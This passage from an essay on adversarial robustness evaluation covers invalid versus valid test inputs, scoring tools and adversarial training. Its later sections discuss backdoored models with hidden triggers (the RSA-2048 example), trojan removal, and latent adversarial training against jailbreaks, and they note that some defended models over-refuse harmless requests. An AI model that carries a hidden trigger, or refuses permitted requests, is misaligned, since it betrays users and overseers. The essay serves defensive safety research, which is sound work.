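In text, stricter rules had the opposite effect. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning, TextFooler succeeded far less often and the same model looked much more robust, because the original score had counted reviews whose meaning had changed as successful attacks. In the table experiments, the scoring had already discarded invalid failures, so adding the rules to the search could only help it find more valid ones. To interpret a change in robustness, a reader needs to know whether the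 old and new scores counted invalid failures.

### Does the attacker know the rules?

It can be reasonable to count an invalid input that makes the model fail as an attack the system survived. If a bank's software checks each application and sets aside any that breaks a rule, an invalid application never reaches the model, so the attack fails. The robustness score against an attack that ignores the rules then measures how well the whole system would withstand someone who doesn't know them.

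Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, made the attacker's knowledge of the rules part of the threat model. They defined five levels of access, from full access to the model down to no access to the model or its training data. At each level, they considered an attacker who knew the rules and one who didn't.

Knowing the rules mattered more than access to the model. In some tests, the attacker had to build a substitute model, find inputs that fooled it and send those to the real one. These attacks never worked unless the attacker knew the rules. An attacker who did could fool standard models for phishing and loans, even with none of the original training data. On botnet traffic, these attacks failed even when the attacker knew the rules.

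Relying on an attacker's ignorance would still be risky. Anyone could guess the loan rule that an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. Other rules describe calculations inside the bank and may be harder to discover. An evaluator could also report the score against an uninformed attacker, but the score against an informed one is the safer basis for choosing a model.

### Which seeds does the score include?

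Robust accuracy also depends on which seeds the evaluator attacks. In these experiments, the researchers attacked only inputs from the class that matters most, such as phishing links or botnet traffic. This makes sense because a criminal wants a phishing link to pass as harmless and has no reason to make a harmless link look like phishing. However, the resulting score leaves out false alarms.

One TabNet model in TabularBench reached 100% robust accuracy on botnet traffic by labelling almost every connection as botnet traffic. It classified only 1.6% of all connections correctly. Simonetto and colleagues recognised that such models had collapsed and left them out of their main figures.

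Less extreme cases are harder to notice. The benchmark's public leaderboard, sorted by robust accuracy, placed an STG model with 98.3% above another with 95.3%. The higher-ranked model classified 43.6% of all connections correctly, and only about one in 79 of its alarms was for a real botnet. The lower-ranked model classified more than 99.9% of connections correctly. The leaderboard lists these figures in other columns, but sorting by robust accuracy ranks the worse detector higher.

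### Discounting implausible inputs

An evaluator could also give implausible failures less weight instead of strictly dividing inputs into valid and invalid. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this, AURORA. They tested it on a model that detects network intrusions from two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and connection state.

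AURORA measures the distance *D* between an altered record and its seed. It stores each category as a row of zeros with a single one, so replacing one category with another changes two entries and adds 2 to the distance. Changes to the numbers add more. The tool then sets a threshold,

*T* = 2*C* + Σ |median(*Xⱼ*)|,

where *C* is the number of categories and the sum runs over the typical values of the rescaled numerical fields. With *x* = *D* − *T*, the weight of a failure is

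- 1, if *D* is no greater than *T*
- 1 − 0.9*x*/*T*, if *x* is between 0 and *T*
- *T*/(20*x* − 10*T*), if *x* is greater than *T*.

HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's predictions by entering values as high as 247,739 in fields that allow only 0 or 1. Its distance of about 147 was far above the threshold of about 4, so AURORA reduced the figure to 0.12%. In the constrained version of the attack, the tool repairs each altered record at the end by rounding to whole numbers where required and keeping a single value per category. This version changed 42.9% of predictions at a distance of 4.0, just under the threshold of 4.05, so AURORA counted the failures in full.

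The threshold is hard to justify as a measure of plausibility. Replacing every category in a record adds exactly 2*C* to the distance, and the threshold is always at least 2*C*, so an attack loses no weight for replacing categories, even all of them. A distance of 4.0 suggests that many of the counted records had both a new protocol and a new connection state.

If the threshold allowed for only one changed category, it would be about 2.05. The weight of a failure at distance 4.0 would then be

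1 − 0.9 × 1.95/2.05 = 0.14,

and the attack's 42.9% would shrink to about 6%. Neither threshold comes from evidence about which records occur in practice.

AURORA also penalizes invalid categories only when the distance is already above the threshold. A record marked with two protocols at once differs from its seed by a single entry, so it can keep its full weight. Even the constrained attack doesn't check whether the protocol and the state belong together. It would accept a record that combines UDP with a reset, even though UDP, unlike TCP, has no message for resetting a connection. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules about such dependencies in future work.

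The tool combines its results into a score from 0 to 100. It subtracts from 100 the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate when the attacker wants a particular answer, the adjusted share of changed predictions, and the relative loss of accuracy. Silva and colleagues report worst-case scores of 73 for the original attacks and 13 for the constrained ones. Their figures also allow two further scores to be worked out for the same model:

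| Attacks | Treatment of implausible results | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Counted in full | 12 |
| Original | Discounted | 73 |
| Constrained versions of the same attacks | Discounted | 56 |
| Constrained versions and A2PM | Discounted | 13 |

The published drop in score from 73 to 13 overstates the effect of the constraints, because the constrained attacks included an extra one, A2PM. The researchers gave A2PM limits for each field, and it changed 89.2% of predictions. Without A2PM, adding the constraints lowers the score from 73 to 56. The remaining drop to 13 comes from A2PM being a better attack.

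AURORA also treats invalid results inconsistently when it calculates the score of 73. It discounts them in the two adjusted percentages but not in the loss of accuracy, which accounts for almost all of the 27 lost points. If it discounted them there too, the score would be close to 100, even though A2PM can fool the model on most records. Silva and colleagues warn that users who test with unsuitable attacks could wrongly conclude that a model is robust.

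### Two validators, opposite results

For images, the choice of validator can have a similar effect. Dola and colleagues used an autoencoder to estimate that 42% of generated tests were invalid on average, then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that calculates how probable an image is. On ordinary images, PixelCNN++ was only slightly more accurate than the autoencoder, wrongly rejecting 0.14% of real digits and wrongly accepting 0.56% of clothing pictures.

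The autoencoder and PixelCNN++ disagreed almost completely about some of the generated images. Of the digits made by DLFuzz, the autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of those targeting three of the classifiers and fewer than 1% of those targeting a fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all the digits for all four. An evaluator who counted only valid failures would therefore count nearly all of the fourth classifier's failures when using the autoencoder and none when using PixelCNN++. In Riccio and Tonella's later study, human judges accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed with one another, so PixelCNN++ was probably wrong if "valid" means recognisable.

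Adding the validator to the search also changed the results here. Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 200 digits per classifier and looked for one valid failure from each. They compared discarding invalid images after the search with using the autoencoder's score to guide it.

| Digit classifier | Valid failures, invalid images discarded afterwards | Valid failures, guided search |
|---|---|---|
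| LeNet-1 | 1 | 29 |
| LeNet-4 | 3 | 54 |
| LeNet-5 | 3 | 56 |
| Custom network | 29 | 52 |

Discarding invalid images makes the custom network look much worse than the other three. With the guided search, it does about as well as LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and LeNet-1 does best. For house numbers, the same classifier has the most failures with both methods. Some of the additional failures may only exploit weaknesses in the autoencoder that guided the search.

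Invalid inputs can also inflate coverage, which is how much of a network the tests exercise. One detailed measure divides each neuron's normal range of activity into 100 parts and counts how many parts the tests reach. DeepXplore's test images for LeNet-4 reached 62.4% of these parts, but the valid images alone reached only 7.1%.

That gap exists partly because DeepXplore produced far more invalid images than valid ones. A fairer comparison used 100 of each on LeNet-1. Separately, the two sets activated almost the same share of neurons, but together they activated 80.8%, compared with 69.2% for the valid images alone. Some of this increase may come from running twice as many tests. But a tester who saw only the combined figure could not tell that half the images were invalid.

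### Repeating a valid question

Some of the drop in a robustness score may come from variation in a language model's answers rather than from unusual inputs. The model can fail even when the search leaves the question unchanged, so the evaluator has to decide whether a model passes a question if it is right on average or only if it is right every time.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well AI agents interpret satellite images of changing land, ran each model three times on 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 88.8% of runs and answered 85.4% of the questions correctly all three times. GPT-6 Luna's figures were 40.4% and 18.6%.

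This choice can also change how models rank. Qwen 3.7 Flash was right in 31.1% of runs, well below GPT-6 Luna. But it answered 19.5% of the questions correctly every time, slightly more than GPT-6 Luna did, because its mistakes were more often on the same questions.

Repeated runs can also reveal a difference that a single run misses. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one group in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The uncertainty ranges of their scores overlapped after the first run.

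An evaluator who compares a model's answers to original and altered questions should repeat the original questions too. Suppose a model answers 90% of the original questions correctly when asked once, but only 80% correctly three times in a row. If the evaluator tries three altered versions of each question and the model answers all three correctly for 78% of the questions, its score appears to drop by 12 points. The alterations explain at most about two of those points, and the rest could come from asking three times.

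### Comparing different kinds of definition

The clearest comparisons above keep the same basic definition and either make it stricter or add its rules to the search. Written rules are harder to compare with a hand-built generator or a learned model of the data, because the sets of valid inputs only partly overlap. For example, a generator that redraws digits as curves can produce a clean outline that a learned model rejects as unlike its training data, and the learned model can produce a textured image that no set of curves would match. We therefore can't predict from theory which definition will give the lower robustness.

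Riccio and Tonella's study of five tools came close to such a comparison. But the researchers collected a fixed number of failures from each tool, regardless of how many attempts it needed, so their results give the share of failures that people accepted as valid, not the share of seeds for which a tool found no failure.

To measure the effect on robustness, an evaluator would need to give each method the same classifier, seeds and number of attempts, and restrict each search to its own definition of valid inputs from the start. People could then label a random sample of the failures from each method, without knowing which method produced them. The evaluator should also include seeds that a method can't represent, such as a digit that the curves can't trace. Leaving these out would change the seeds as well as the definition, and could make a classifier look more robust only because the hardest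 inputs were missing.

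## Can a failure on an impossible input still matter?

A failure on an invalid input can be useful even if it doesn't count towards a robustness score. Developers can train the system on that input, use similar tests to guard against inputs that nobody can build yet, or trace the failure to a mistake that the system also makes on valid inputs.

### Training on cheap invalid examples

Adversarial training needs many examples, and valid ones can take a long time to make. AIMED, an attack that alters a malicious Windows program and runs the result to check that it still works, takes about 45 seconds per example. PGD, the gradient search from image research, takes 0.002 seconds, but it only alters the program's list of features and doesn't produce a program.

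In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on invalid examples, which take little compute to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. For text, the invalid examples had altered letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic attack was TextFooler, which swaps synonyms. For botnet traffic and malware, PGD supplied the invalid examples. The realistic attack on botnet traffic was FENCE, which changes traffic records without breaking the rules that link their fields, and the realistic attack on malware was AIMED. The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

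| Task | Standard training | Trained on invalid examples | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Traffic from the Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on the invalid examples worked fully for botnet traffic, partly for text and hardly at all for malware. Using four times as many did not close the gap for text or malware. Obeying more rules didn't help with malware either, since training on feature lists from an evolutionary search that satisfied every rule the researchers had written left robust accuracy at 75.8%. As with Drebin, a list of features can be consistent without matching any working program.

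Two details complicate the comparison. Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often changes a text's meaning, so some of the "realistic" texts may be invalid too. The malware detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no gradient, so PGD had to attack a substitute neural network. But the evolutionary search doesn't need gradients, and its examples were no more useful.

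Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how closely the invalid examples resemble the realistic ones. They compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, and their sizes using a ratio they call aggressiveness:

distance from the seed to the altered input ÷ distance from the seed to the nearest correctly classified input of the class the attacker wants.

The two attacks changed botnet traffic records in nearly the same direction, with average similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, but the similarity for malware was only 0.39. AIMED also moved programs an average of about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while PGD moved them only 0.02 times that distance.

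This fits the malware result but doesn't explain why training worked better for botnet traffic than for text. The text attacks were also similar in direction (0.89 to 0.92) and size, but their examples may have differed in coverage. For positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than those with altered letters. The study covered only three tasks, so it can't establish which property matters most.

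Simonetto and colleagues concluded more confidently in 2023 that training on examples that ignore the rules is sufficient for tabular models. On loan applications, it raised a TabTransformer's robust accuracy against CAA from 13.5% to 70.8%, close to its 74.5% on unaltered applications. "Sufficient" seems too strong for some of their other results. On phishing links, the TabTransformer improved from 8.8% to only 56.7%, and on loan applications, VIME reached only 14.7%. They also compared this method with standard training, so the results don't show whether training on valid examples would have worked better.

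Training on one kind of invalid example can even weaken a model against other attacks. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier against small pixel changes, and most of the resulting versions became more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. A developer who trains on invalid examples therefore still needs some valid attacks to check the result. The approach can save time, because checking takes fewer valid examples than training would. Dyrmishi and colleagues expect that if a small trial brings no improvement, a larger one won't either.

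### Inputs that nobody can build yet

Testers can't produce some inputs that a model may still receive one day. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a model that misbehaves only when its input contains those primes, which it can check with one multiplication. Even a tester who knew exactly how the model worked couldn't produce the input that triggers the misbehavior, and made-up primes wouldn't trigger it.

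*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, develops Christiano's proposed solution. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if it would. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful both count as acceptable, so the requirement should not make the model's task much harder.

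The descriptions need their own validity rule. Any model would fail on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because that description assumes the failure it is supposed to test for. Christiano therefore wants it to be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably under every permitted description, since a loose rule would admit tests that no model could pass. He also wants it to be easy for the adversary to find a description that exposes a bad model, and too strict a rule might exclude that description.

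Hubinger suggests replacing the strict rule with a weight. For a description *α*, the risk is roughly

*P*(*α* comes true in deployment) · *P*(unacceptable behaviour | *α*).

If the primes have a 10% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave with 90% probability, the risk is 9%. A description that can never come true adds no risk, however badly the model would behave. This proposal therefore supports testing inputs that are impossible to build now, but not inputs that can never occur.

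The main difficulty is estimating both probabilities without an example to run. Hubinger gives this job to a more capable version of the same model, with people involved at first, and relies on tools for understanding what the model computes. But if the model can't be trusted, an overseer built from it may not be either. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers already trust, which works only if they catch problems while that version can still recognise them.

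The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has explored a related idea in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over inputs. A program would examine the model's internals to estimate how often the model fails on that distribution, even if failures are too rare to find by sampling. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate on every distribution the adversary can find. The distribution doesn't need to resemble deployment, because the estimate is only a training signal.

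Suppose a failure requires three properties, each of which appears in 2 of 10,000 inputs. Treating the properties as independent gives an estimated failure rate of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion, but the real rate could be much higher if they tend to occur together. Training against a poor estimate could also teach the model to exploit the estimate's errors instead of behaving better. The method doesn't yet solve Christiano's example. Any distribution the adversary could write would give the correct primes almost no probability, so the failure would barely affect the estimate.

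### Changing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training directly changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, so it doesn't even need a description of the input. There may be no input that would produce the altered activations, whereas a latent search in a generator always ends with an input that the tester can look at.

Casper and colleagues write the model as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* computes the activations at a chosen layer and *g* turns them into an output. Training solves

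min over *θ* of Σ max over *δ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*), with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The inner search looks for the small change *δ* that most increases the error *L*. The outer search adjusts the model's weights *θ* so that the model gives the right answer *y* despite that change. If a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave, some internal state must link the trigger to the misbehavior, and a small change might produce that state without the trigger. In the RSA example, the change would only have to imitate the internal signal that the primes are correct.

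Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every internal state. To avoid irrelevant states, they keep each activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples. This still allows combinations that never occur, just as separate bounds on each field of a loan application would.

To test the method, they planted "trojans", hidden triggers that set off a chosen wrong response, and then trained the models without those triggers. For photographs, latent training balanced accuracy on normal images with resistance to trojans and 18 new kinds of attack better than ordinary adversarial training did. For text generation, it removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another. Some settings of both methods made the trojans stronger.

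In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues made the attack more specific by searching for internal changes that cause a chosen bad behaviour. They tried it on five language models with secret trigger words that led to harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", ordinary training on preferred answers raised the average score from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding internal changes raised it to 2.78. Without the trigger, the two trained versions scored 4.13 and 3.92, so adding internal changes lowered the score only slightly. The researchers did not use the trigger in training.

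This is encouraging for Christiano's problem, but the tests were easier because Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A model could also spread its check for a trigger across many layers, so that no small change would have the same effect as detecting the trigger.

Researchers have continued to develop the method. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random internal changes, then blends the trained model with the original to preserve its abilities. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the targeted version as a comparison, with 16 search steps for each change and changes applied at four points in the model. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to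 keep rejecting undesirable personality statements while internal changes push it to agree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the resources needed by not training all of the model's parameters.

*MixAT* (2025) provides the best evidence on whether impossible inputs add anything to realistic ones. It alters embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Most altered embeddings match no real text. The researchers trained the language model Zephyr-7B on altered embeddings, on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, and on combinations of the two, then attacked it with real text.

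| Training | Requests for which at least one attack worked | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| Altered embeddings only | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and altered embeddings, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Altered embeddings of rewordings, mixed with those of plain requests | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Neither rewordings nor impossible embeddings protected the model well alone. Adding impossible embeddings to the rewordings lowered the attackers' success from 77.5% to 15%, although every attack in the test used real text. This is good evidence that invalid examples can be useful in training, at least when they start close to realistic ones. However, the model also refused more harmless requests.

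Later results also suggest that the choice of realistic examples matters. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rephrases a request in the past tense or translates it. They got much higher robustness by combining altered embeddings with varied, likely prompts from another language model. When *CHASE* (2026) kept the training process the same but replaced its own attacks with those of an older method, PAIR, the average reduction in attack success fell from 43.2% to 28.6%.

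### Tracing a failure to its cause

An impossible input can also expose a faulty rule that affects possible inputs. Suppose the travel-claims model approves a claim for 9,000 "QZX", a currency that doesn't exist. Perhaps it ignores the amount whenever it doesn't recognise the currency. The tester can check this with a claim for 9,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth far more than 500 euros. If the model approves the dinars but rejects 9,000 euros, the tester has found a failure on a valid input, probably with the same cause. If it rejects both, the flaw may affect only made-up currencies.

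When the cause is less obvious, the tester can undo the changes to the invalid input one at a time to find which ones the failure depends on. The tester can then make those changes to a valid input, correct any fields that depend on them, and see whether the system fails again. Other valid changes of similar size serve as a control. If they cause failures just as often, the system may be fragile to changes in general, and the suspected rule may not be the cause.

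The botnet experiment comes close to such a confirmation. PGD altered every field it was allowed to change, but made by far its largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. FENCE, which obeyed the rules, also changed this field most. Training on PGD's invalid records stopped FENCE's valid attacks, which suggests both had exploited the same weakness. Changing only that field would test this more directly, because the average changes don't show whether changing it alone was enough to fool the detector.

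A later failure on a valid input doesn't confirm an earlier failure on an invalid one if the causes differ. No one disputes that KataGo failed when it lost rings of stones, but that is a different mistake from passing too early, so it doesn't settle the argument about the first attack.

Searching among valid inputs from the start is usually better than using invalid failures for diagnosis, provided a good way to search them exists. Invalid failures are more useful as clues when valid inputs are hard to make, as with working malware. Failing to find a valid counterpart doesn't prove that none exists, especially if the search was brief.

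### What acting on invalid failures costs

If checking one invalid failure takes half an hour and 2% of the checks lead to a valid failure, finding each valid failure takes 25 hours on average. A direct search that takes five hours to find one would be a better use of the time. Developers who make repairs without this check may waste even more effort by fixing behaviour that no user or attacker will encounter.

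Repairs can also make a system worse at its ordinary work, by amounts that vary widely. Training the Neris botnet detector on invalid records lowered its score for separating botnet traffic from normal traffic from 97.5 to 97.3, while training on valid records lowered it to 96.6. Sheshadri and colleagues' method lowered Llama-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.8% to 61.3%. But when *MixAT* tried latent adversarial training on Zephyr-7B, one version's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both warn that the method is hard to tune.

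Developers may also learn to ignore valid reports if they receive too many invalid ones. If 2% of reports reveal a real flaw, a developer would read 49 that don't for each one that does. An evaluator can reduce this problem by listing invalid failures separately and reporting one as a bug only after finding a valid counterpart. That policy would be dangerous for a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, because the first valid example might be the input that causes the harm. In such cases, developers have to decide whether the possible damage justifies a repair they can't fully test.
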